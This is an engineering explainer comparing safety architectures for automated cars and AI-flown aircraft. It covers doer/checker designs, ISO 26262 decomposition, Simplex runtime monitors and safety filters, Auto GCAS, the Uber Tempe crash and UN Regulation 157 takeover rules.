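An earlier American project required more work on flight-critical software. To prepare the X-62A, a modified F-16, for dogfights flown by AI agents, its team changed over 100,000 lines of this software across 21 test flights, according to the U.S. Air Force. The contrast is consistent with Saab's claim that its partition saved effort, but does not prove the claim, because close-range dogfights demand more violent manoeuvres than long-range combat and the X-62A is a research aircraft that engineers modify routinely. The Gripen had a pilot aboard who could take over, so its flights did not test whether the partition alone would have kept the aircraft safe.

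### Doers and checkers in cars

Car engineers use a related pattern called doer/checker. The doer channel plans the car's path and drives, while the checker channel examines each plan and can veto it. In the motorway car, the doer might plan to move into the next lane, and the checker would block the manoeuvre if it found another vehicle there. The pattern is a form of runtime monitor, and deciding when a checker should step in is a large subject of its own.

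A checker catches more faults when it is more separate from the doer. *SafeDSE* (2026) compares safety designs and lists the faults that each one covers. A checker on the same processor as the doer can detect an implausible plan, and a checker on another processor can still do so when the doer's hardware fails. Identical programs on two processors would produce the same wrong answer, but a checker that is also designed differently is less likely to repeat a mistake in the doer's software.

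Separation also affects how much work each channel needs under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. The standard gives each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid harm. Requirements below A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

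ISO 26262 lets engineers split a demanding requirement between independent channels, a step called decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can be divided in three ways:

- ASIL B for each channel
- ASIL C for one channel and ASIL A for the other
- ASIL D for one channel and QM for the other

The last option suits a doer/checker design. A doer may contain millions of lines of code and learned components that nobody knows how to bring to ASIL D. If the checker meets the whole safety requirement by itself, engineers can develop the doer to the ordinary standard.

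The rule applies only if each channel that shares a requirement can meet it alone, a condition that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) takes from part 9 of the standard. Suppose the requirement is that the car must not hit a stationary vehicle ahead. A checker that relies on the doer's list of nearby objects will miss any vehicle the list omits. To meet the requirement alone, the checker must detect vehicles independently of the doer.

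*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes one solution. A "comfort channel" drives, and a simpler safety mechanism takes over through an arbiter only if the comfort channel responds inadequately. The mechanism evaluates the danger separately for each sensor and acts when at least two agree. To see the benefit, suppose a car has three sensors, each of which misses 1 per cent of obstacles, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least two miss the same obstacle is

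3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 per cent. False alarms fall by the same factor if each sensor also raises them 1 per cent of the time. If any one sensor could trigger braking, the car would miss almost nothing but would see a false alarm in nearly 3 per cent of cases. Real sensors often fail together, in fog for example, so the true improvement is smaller.

### One, two or three channels

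A veto is enough only when something else can take over the driving. The motorway car must keep driving until the person answers a takeover request, and a driverless taxi has nobody to answer one. Designers therefore add a third, fallback channel that can bring the car to a safe stop.

| | One channel | Doer/checker | Doer/checker/fallback | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving program plans a dangerous path | The car follows it | The checker blocks it | The checker blocks it and the fallback drives | The other two outvote it |
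| Driving program stops working | Automated driving ends | Automated driving ends | The fallback drives to a stop | The other two continue |
| Programs able to drive | One | One | Two, one of them simple | Three |
| Main weakness | All the software must meet the full requirement | Nothing takes over the driving | The car usually abandons its journey | Sound plans may differ |

Majority voting works well for numbers such as speed, where three healthy channels should nearly agree, but less well for driving plans. Three programs might produce different plans for avoiding a fallen branch: pass it on the left, pass it on the right, or stop. All three plans may be safe, but none has a majority, and averaging the first two would steer the car into the branch.

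The Autonomous, an industry group started by the automotive software company TTTech Auto, compared published designs in a 2023 report. Its working group judged them on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and how well they handle hazards that arise without any fault. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safetronic 2024* (2024) summarises the findings. The designs rated most suitable for highly automated driving all combined a doer, a checker and a fallback. The ratings were qualitative, so they support a preference but don't show how much safer one design is than another. The group also identified making the channels independent enough in real hardware as a key difficulty.

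Real designs often save parts by making the fallback smaller. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a BMW system with two channels that can each drive. The normal channel spreads its work over several control units, while the fallback uses a single unit to plan the path and control the car. The system has three fallback modes. A similar design in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) picks its mode according to which part has failed. This approach needs fewer components than full duplication, but engineers must also verify the logic that picks the mode, which is itself critical software.

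*The Safety Shell* (2023) argues that simple fallbacks give up too many journeys for safety. It proposes several channels that can each continue the trip, an arbiter that chooses among them, and a basic escape manoeuvre as the last resort. This makes the car more available but requires more driving software. The arbiter must also avoid switching often, because frequent changes of plan are uncomfortable for passengers and make the car hard for other drivers to predict.

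### Where the two sectors differ

Certified software is easier to separate from the rest in an aircraft than in a car. Flight software can keep a jet level and above a minimum height using mostly the jet's own speed, position and attitude, though it needs outside information to avoid other aircraft. A car's safe path depends from one second to the next on other vehicles and pedestrians, so its checker must perceive the surroundings, which is the hardest part of what the doer does.

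Because of this difference, the two vehicles need different redundancy. The jet needs flight controls that survive a fault, but it can keep flying without its mission autonomy, although it loses the mission. A driverless car cannot safely lose all its driving software while moving, so it needs a second way to perceive, steer and brake. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) found that General Motors and Waymo both described duplicates of all critical subsystems in their safety reports.

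Cost is the main reason to avoid adding computers to cars, while weight matters more in aircraft. An extra €200 computer in each of 500,000 cars adds €100 million. The same sum spread over the roughly 1,000 CCA that the Air Force intends to field would come to €100,000 per jet. Each extra computer on a jet also needs power and cooling, and its weight reduces the fuel or weapons the jet can carry. Both sectors therefore share hardware between programs, which makes it harder to prove that the programs are kept separate.

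The sectors differ most over who owns the interface. The US government owns A-GRA and can make suppliers follow it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes production contracts under which a pool of six mission-software suppliers must continuously comply with the standard. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier for the first group of jets by summer 2027, but it can buy licences from any of the six over six years. Car makers mostly keep their designs proprietary, and Fraunhofer IKS notes that this makes them hard to compare. Proprietary designs let a car maker tune its checker closely to one doer, but they also require a regulator to understand a new boundary with every design.

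### Valid commands that are wrong

A partition stops programs from interfering with each other, but it does not make their commands correct. For example, the jet's mission autonomy might misidentify a decoy as a hostile aircraft and follow it, leaving the crewed fighter unprotected. The flight software would still accept its commands if every heading was within the jet's airspace, every speed was safe and every message arrived on time.

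Two programs can also interpret the same valid message differently. If the mission autonomy requests 300 metres above the ground and the flight software reads it as 300 metres above sea level, the jet could hit a hill. A shared standard reduces this risk by defining its terms. Liu and Noble report work to make A-GRA's definitions more precise and to make the conditions for using them testable. In June 2026 they still listed managing permitted zones and handling errors among the capabilities to exercise in flight tests.

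Cars have the same weakness. At roadworks, a doer might follow old lane markings into a closed but empty lane. A checker that checks only for collisions would detect no problem until the car reached the barrier. Because nothing in the electronics has failed, this kind of error is covered by ISO 21448 rather than its companion standard ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions.

Engineers can add checks based on more knowledge of the task. A fuel limit would eventually end the jet's chase, and a map of current roadworks would let the checker reject the closed lane. Cofer questions whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the learned component they guard. A check that could distinguish a decoy from a real aircraft would need sensors and recognition software much like the mission autonomy's own, and those would need certification too.

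## Runtime monitors that can take control away

A fuel limit or a height limit blocks one bad command at a time. A stronger safeguard removes a program from control just before it puts the vehicle in a position that no other program could rescue it from. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, has four parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it. It may be a learned component, complicated conventional software or a human pilot.
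- The fallback controller is simpler and performs worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the vehicle safe.
- The monitor compares the vehicle's state and the requested command with a safety limit.
- The switch connects one of the two controllers to the vehicle.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the pattern to about 20 years earlier. Engineers certify the fallback and the switching logic in advance, but they don't have to certify the advanced controller. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they replace that controller. This is the best technical argument for the US Air Force's hope of changing mission software quickly. Hobbs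 and colleagues also caution that a monitor should increase confidence in a controller that people already have some reason to trust.

### The last point at which the fallback can recover

A car travelling at 160 km/h towards a wall half a metre away is in an allowed state, because it has not hit anything yet, but not a recoverable one, because no brakes could stop it in time. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe from then on. It depends on the fallback as well as the surroundings, so a car with better brakes has a larger recoverable set.

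Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at speed v and the fallback brakes at a steady rate b. The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so its state is recoverable if the gap to the queue is at least that long. At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², the gap must be at least 40 m.

At each check, the monitor predicts where the requested command would take the car by the next check. If that state is recoverable, the monitor passes the command on, and if not, the fallback takes over.

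A monitor that waited until the gap was exactly 40 m would act too late, because sensing, computing and switching all take time. Suppose the sensor data are 0.1 seconds old, the next check is up to 0.1 seconds away, the calculation takes 0.05 seconds and the brakes need 0.25 seconds to bite. The total delay, τ, is half a second. In the worst case the advanced controller is accelerating at a rate a throughout, so the monitor must act while

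d ≥ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b

If the car accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during the delay, it travels 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s, from which it needs another 44.1 m to stop. The limit is now about 54 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common general method, which shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long each time step lasts.

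The recoverable set of a real vehicle rarely has such a simple formula. Engineers can calculate a set in advance and store it, which makes each check quick, but the calculation becomes intractable for complicated vehicles and usually yields a set smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state during every check. The simulation only has to reach a state known to be safe indefinitely, which is usually a standstill for a car and can be circling in clear air for a fixed-wing aircraft. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but its errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

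Simulating the escape also allows the fallback to be unverified. The fallback proposes escape routes, a verified monitor checks each one, and the vehicle stores the latest route that passed. If the fallback fails to find a new route, the vehicle follows the stored one.

The switch also needs a rule for returning control, so that the two controllers do not keep alternating. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum dwell time, like the one in the jet's worked example, set long enough for the vehicle to settle under the fallback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) return control once the vehicle is well inside a region where the fallback is provably stable, which avoids waiting for a fixed period after the vehicle has recovered (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*).

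### Adjusting a command

A switch can only accept or replace a command. A safety filter finds the acceptable command closest to the requested one. At every moment it chooses the command u that minimises

‖u − u_requested‖²

subject to

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The symbols are easiest to follow with the same car, ignoring delays.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| x | The vehicle's state | Gap d and speed v |
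| u | The command sent to the vehicle | Acceleration, negative for braking |
| f(x) | How the state changes without a command | The gap shrinks at speed v |
| g(x) | How strongly a command affects each part of the state | Speed changes by u each second; the gap has no direct response |
| h(x) | A safety score, positive inside the protected set and zero at its edge | d − v²/10 |
| ∇h(x) | How the score responds to each part of the state | It rises by 1 per metre of gap and falls by v/5 per m/s of speed |
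| α | An increasing function, zero when h is zero | Half of h per second |

The expression f(x) + g(x)u is the rate at which the state changes. Its product with ∇h(x) is the rate at which the safety score changes. The condition therefore lets the score fall quickly when it is high, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it reaches zero.

At 20 m/s, the condition is u ≤ h/8 − 5. The next table shows the result when the advanced controller requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² at four gaps.

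| Gap | Safety score | Command after the filter | Command after a Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 | 0 | 1 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 | −2.5 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies its condition, but starts to intervene much earlier. A passenger would probably prefer gradual braking, while a fighter pilot flying low on purpose might prefer a monitor that acts only at the last moment. A different α would make the filter act later and more abruptly.

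The score must also respond directly to the command, which is why the car's score includes its speed. If h were only the gap, braking would not immediately affect its rate of change, because braking changes speed first and distance only afterwards. Finding a suitable h for a complicated vehicle is the hardest part of the method.

Researchers disagree about how smoothly filters behave. Hobbs and colleagues favour them because their output varies smoothly, whereas a switch can chatter back and forth. Jäger and colleagues warn that small fluctuations near the edge can turn the constraint on and off, causing the same chattering. Both can be true, because the smoothness comes from the equations and the fluctuations come from real measurements. Jäger and colleagues also object that the optimisation some vehicles require has no dependable limit on its computing time, and that conflicting constraints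 may leave no acceptable command. A filter therefore still needs a simple fallback for when the calculation fails.

### The aviation standard

Aviation has a published standard for these designs, ASTM F3269. The first edition, from October 2017, covered uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, F3269-21, is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which no longer restricts it to uncrewed aircraft by name. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative way to meet safety requirements when a function is too complex for the usual design-time assurance, or when it was bought off the shelf and not built to aerospace standards.

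The standard defines the components of a runtime-assurance system. It sets requirements and best practices for determining safe boundaries and for how much of the function's behaviour the system covers. The protective components must meet design-assurance requirements, so the most demanding assurance work shifts from the advanced controller to the monitor, switch and fallback. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first edition followed the Simplex pattern and the second also allows filters.

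Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including some from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing and the German aerospace centre DLR, explained the thinking behind the revision. Their involvement suggests that regulators and manufacturers take the approach seriously, but it does not commit the FAA to approving any aircraft that uses it.

### Auto GCAS

The best-established runtime monitor in either sector is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects aircraft from human error. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in autumn 2014, and it reached the F-35 in late 2019. The pilot is the advanced controller, and the fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

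Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery manoeuvre began now. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer, and starts the manoeuvre when the path meets the buffer. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. The engineers used a fixed manoeuvre instead of calculating the best escape for each situation because they could verify it in advance and pilots already knew it from their training.

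In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues give examples of the system's three ranked requirements, which put preventing collisions last.

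| Priority | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | No recovery during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed or after a fault in a supporting system; the pilot can interrupt a recovery |
| 2 | Do not impede the pilot | No recovery during landing; the pilot can switch the system off or choose the level of protection |
| 3 | Avoid collisions | Recovery when the predicted path meets the terrain and its buffer |

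Under this order, Auto GCAS must not intervene if a supporting system fails, even when the aircraft is heading for a mountain. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The second priority led the engineers to measure when an intervention becomes a nuisance. They defined "time available" as the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started the recovery when they reached their comfort limit, and rated its timing and their anxiety. The study produced a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time available than that doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. An aircraft descending at 200 metres a second loses 300 metres in that time, so the engineers gave up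 a considerable margin to avoid bothering pilots.

Pilots keep final authority over the system. They can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, or select a "min" mode that shrinks the buffers for low flying and gives less protection. Human override and automatic rescue rarely conflict here, because an unconscious pilot gives no commands.

Hobbs and Li credit Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s by 2023. These rescues are stronger evidence than simulation because the emergencies were real. But the count leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries that were unnecessary, so it doesn't measure how often either error occurs.

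### When several monitors disagree

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) gives an uncrewed aircraft a separate monitor for each danger, including terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy* limits each module to a single safety function. Small separate monitors are easier to verify than one large one, and engineers can add another without redesigning the rest.

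Two monitors may demand different manoeuvres at the same time. EVAA sends their requests to a central module, the Moral Compass, which gives control to the monitor responding to the danger with the worst consequences. Its rules put people before property and property before the mission. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, EVAA may sometimes let an uncrewed aircraft be damaged or destroyed to avoid a crewed one.

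Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, say that ASTM set up a working group to capture the EVAA concept, which led to the 2017 standard. EVAA also includes two components that are not in the standard's basic diagram. An integrity manager checks the system's health and the consistency of its data, and a second switch lets the safety monitors keep working in an emergency when some of those checks fail.

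Flight tests with a small uncrewed aircraft, which began in May 2017, examined how the monitors interacted when engineers had not integrated them with each other. In one test the aircraft was following a planned route near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* lists resolving the conflict between route-following, boundary and ground-collision control as an accomplishment. The slides give no success rate, so the test shows that the ranking can work but not how reliably.

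The project later moved to a larger uncrewed aircraft, the 120-pound HQ-90, with a staged test plan. In the first stage, EVAA only read the sensors. In the second, an operator triggered each avoidance manoeuvre by hand so engineers could measure how much space it needed. EVAA successfully flew these manoeuvres in a simulator. Only the third stage would let the ground and air monitors intervene by themselves, and the fourth would add other monitors, such as a forced-landing system.

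Ranking the monitors has a weakness even when the order is right. If an aircraft is about to both hit a hill and leave its permitted airspace, EVAA avoids the hill first and may cross the boundary in doing so. A monitor that considered both dangers together might find a climbing turn that avoids both. The US Air Force's integrated system for avoiding ground and air collisions works this way, but Hobbs and colleagues say integration greatly increases cost and development time.

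The order is also harder to set for a combat aircraft such as the uncrewed jet, because its mission may be to protect a crewed fighter. To rank missions correctly, the Moral Compass would need information about which ones protect people.

### A safe distance between cars

The most widely discussed formal rule for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For two cars travelling in the same lane, the rule gives the shortest gap that lets the rear car stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes:

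d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2bᵣ − v_f²/2b_f

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at a rate a during this time and then brakes at no less than bᵣ, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The first three terms have the same form as the switching limit for the stationary queue. The last term is the distance the front car travels before it stops.

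Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the acceleration is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 m before braking, by which time its speed is 31 m/s, and another 120.1 m while it brakes. The front car stops in 56.25 m. The required gap is

15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 ≈ 79 m

The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows what would happen if the rear car had left a gap of 79 m.

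| What happens | Gap needed | Result with a 79 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars brake as assumed | 79 m | The rear car stops just in time |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 119 m | It hits the front car at 56 km/h |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 90 m | The rear car hits it at 34 km/h |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 103 m | It hits the front car at 49 km/h |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 39 m | It stops with 40 m to spare |

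A wet road could easily account for the difference between 4 and 3 m/s². If a designer chose cautious values for every term, the car would obey the rule but be hard to use. Even 79 m is a gap of 2.6 seconds, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into it, forcing the car to slow down and open a new one.

RSS therefore guarantees only that a car obeying it will not hit the car in front, provided that the braking and response times stay within their assumed limits and the measured gap and speeds are correct. It cannot stop another driver from hitting the car from behind. It also provides a useful way to divide the work between developers and regulators, because a regulator can debate a number such as bᵣ without having to understand the software that plans the car's path.

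### Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo came with forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design disabled both monitors whenever its own system was engaged, without replacing them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its final report in 2019. Uber had given two reasons for the design. The Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The car's brake module also had no rule for deciding between braking commands from two systems, so it was unsettled which system had authority over the brakes.

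Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. When it identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed its response by a second. Uber had added this delay because the system raised false alarms. The company was relying on the person in the driver's seat to deal with real emergencies, but that person was looking at a phone.

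The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Further factors were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

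The NTSB concluded that disabling the Volvo's factory systems without fully replacing their capabilities had removed a layer of safety and increased the risk to the public. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement for the investigators. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo's own simulations call for some caution, but Uber also accepted the point and later kept the factory systems active during automated driving.

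### Missed and needless interventions

Auto GCAS and Uber's delay were both meant to avoid needless interventions. The Auto GCAS engineers measured when an alert pilot would act and set the system to intervene just after that. Uber, by contrast, postponed action until a collision was nearly certain, although the person who was supposed to act first might not have been watching.

| | Missed intervention | Needless intervention |
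|---|---|---|
| Fighter | The aircraft hits the ground | The pilot loses the attack, and may switch the monitor off |
| Car | The car hits someone | The following car may hit it, and the driver may switch the monitor off |
| Uncrewed jet | The jet leaves its airspace or crashes | The jet abandons its mission |

Needless interventions are dangerous partly because they can lead people to turn the monitor off, which leaves them without its protection in later emergencies. Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more once they knew it was 98 per cent reliable, but one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Passengers in a driverless taxi usually can't disable its monitor, so the pressure to do so falls on the developer, as it did at Uber.

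Needless interventions are also hard to keep rare, because a monitor runs many checks for every real emergency. Suppose it checks ten times a second and wrongly intervenes once in a million checks, or about once every 28 hours. If a real emergency occurs once in 100,000 hours, the monitor will intervene needlessly 3,600 times for each useful intervention. Requiring several successive checks to agree would remove many false alarms, but each extra check adds to the delay and so shrinks the recoverable set.

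### Monitors for learned controllers

Learned components are the main reason for the current interest in runtime assurance. Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex design on a wheeled robot that had to stay within a metre of a path. Its advanced controller had learned to follow the path by imitation. The design used several fallback controllers, each able to recover from different situations, and let the learned controller continue as long as at least one of them could still rescue the robot. Together, the fallbacks can recover from more situations than any one of them could alone, so no single fallback has to handle them all.

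The switching logic took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, and even the worst case was less than a tenth of the time between commands. The worst case matters more because a safety guarantee has to hold in every cycle. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor only had to predict one step ahead. The team then used a more realistic simulation to find how far ahead it had to predict when the robot departed from those equations, and tests on the real robot produced a similar result. The results are encouraging for real-time use, but the robot's top speed was 1.5 m/s, so it can stop far more easily than a car on a motorway.

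In other designs the safety score h is a neural network, and engineers have to check that it is valid. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts the region the vehicle could reach in the near future and checks the score only there. If a state has six variables and each needs 100 test points, checking every possible state takes 100⁶ points, or a trillion, while a single path through those states may need only about 100. In a case study of a satellite approaching another object, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation.

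The proof behind this monitor requires that the vehicle stay within the predicted region and that each check finish before the next observation. If a vehicle takes four seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must predict 4.2 seconds ahead and complete each check in less than 0.1 seconds. A check gives no assurance beyond the period it predicts, so the vehicle needs a working fallback whenever a check fails.

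*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer around systems that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current chatbots. These models would help build an explicit description of the scene that other software can check, but they would not control the vehicle directly. The paper is a research agenda and presents no evidence that the design works.

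### What the proof takes for granted

A proof about a Simplex switch shows that the vehicle stays safe, provided that the monitor's estimate of the vehicle's state is correct, the model of its motion is accurate, and the fallback and switching logic run correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash the fallback or the switching logic, which breaks the last condition and removes the guarantee. Partitioning and separate hardware help to prevent this.

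Engineers can allow for small errors in the vehicle's measured state. If the measured gap to the next car may be wrong by 3 m, they can add 3 m to the required distance. They can also replace a single predicted path with the range of paths that wind, tyre grip and sensor noise might produce, and require all of them to be safe. Each allowance makes the monitor intervene earlier, which leads to more unnecessary interventions.

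Engineers can't allow for every perception error with a safety margin. A car's sensors may miss a pedestrian, or its software may classify her as a fixed object. Zheng and colleagues note that sensor noise, hidden objects and unfamiliar conditions inevitably affect the scene description that later software checks. They would require perception software to report when it is uncertain so that the monitor can slow the vehicle, but this fails when the software makes an error without reporting uncertainty.

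The gap is narrower for Auto GCAS because the ground stays where the map shows it, and the aircraft can cross-check its own position and movement before it acts. A car's monitor has to find people and vehicles that aren't on any map. A certifying authority therefore needs evidence about the car's perception as well as the proof about the switch, because even a correct monitor will let the car drive on if the perception system wrongly reports an empty road.

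## Handing control back to a person on board

Engineers can test a fallback program before anyone relies on it, but in the motorway car the first fallback is a person who may have been reading a moment earlier. UN Regulation 157 sets out what the car must check before it hands control to that person and how it must do so.

### The takeover sequence

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. A car may exceed 60 km/h, the original limit, only if it can change lanes while bringing itself to a stop. Several kinds of event require the car to issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

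| Trigger | When the car must issue the request |
|---|---|
| A limit known in advance, such as a motorway exit | Early enough that the car could stop by itself before reaching it |
| An unexpected limit, such as roadworks or missing lane markings | On detecting it |
| A fault that stops the system from meeting the regulation | On detecting it |
| The driver leaves the seat | After more than one second |
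| The driver unfastens the seat belt | At once |
| The driver seems unavailable | After 15 seconds of warning at the latest |
| The driver presses a pedal or switches on an indicator | At once, if the input is firm enough to be deliberate |

The request begins with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. The car also shuts off any film or game on its own displays. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning and, if it is moving, add a vibration. The car keeps driving during the request and may slow down, but it shouldn't normally stop. If the driver hasn't responded, the car may begin stopping by itself once at least 10 seconds have passed since the request began, or immediately after a severe fault.

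At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally intends for this stop, takes another 160 metres or so. The request to take over for a motorway exit must therefore come more than half a kilometre before the exit. An unexpected obstacle may come into view much later than that, so the regulation requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle without relying on the driver, at any speed at which the system operates.

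The regulation limits which inputs count as taking over. A driver who is holding the wheel can switch the system off by steering firmly or by overriding it with the brake or accelerator. Pressing a pedal with no hands on the wheel only triggers a request to take over, because switching the system off would leave nobody steering. During a request, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. The driver can also use a dedicated off switch, which designers must protect against accidental use.

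Once the system is off, the car must not switch to a lesser mode that keeps steering or holding its speed. This prevents the driver from believing that the car is still doing part of the driving. Automatic emergency braking stays on, and the car is allowed to weaken or block a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision.

The car must first check whether someone is there to respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control, within the last 30 seconds. If a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, the car may take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 seconds and then wait 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over. It can therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it starts to stop. This delay is tolerable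 only because the system can still drive, and it would be far too long for a system that needed supervision.

### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, many with about 20 participants, for a total of 4,556 people. The automation drove, often while the person read or used a phone, and researchers timed how long the person took to brake, steer or press a button after a request to take over or a hazard. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars.

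The studies yielded 520 average times, one for each experimental condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. In the 14 studies that gave both a mean and a median, the mean was about 12 per cent higher, which suggests a typical median near 2.4 seconds.

The slowest average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where nobody needed to hurry. Across the pooled data, people took an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent. Takeover time therefore depends on how quickly people choose to respond as well as how quickly they can. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds. People were one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment, which is a problem for designers because an owner may go weeks between requests and never get that practice.

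Ten seconds is well above these averages, but averages don't show how long the slowest people take. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the same analysis, that individuals could have taken much longer than the means and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator experiment with 30 participants and 18 scenarios, found a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.62. If reaction times followed a bell curve with those figures, a 10-second takeover would be practically impossible. Yet Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite earlier work by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

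The average takeover time gives little information about a group of drivers. Suppose two groups both have a median of 2.5 seconds, and the logarithms of their times follow a bell curve, but the second group's times vary more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the logarithm | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Median | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Mean | 2.8 s | 3.2 s |
| Drivers who need more than 10 s | 1 in 360 | 1 in 42 |

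The mean times differ by less than half a second, but more than eight times as many drivers in group B would still be getting ready when the car was allowed to begin stopping. A test with 20 people would probably not detect the difference.

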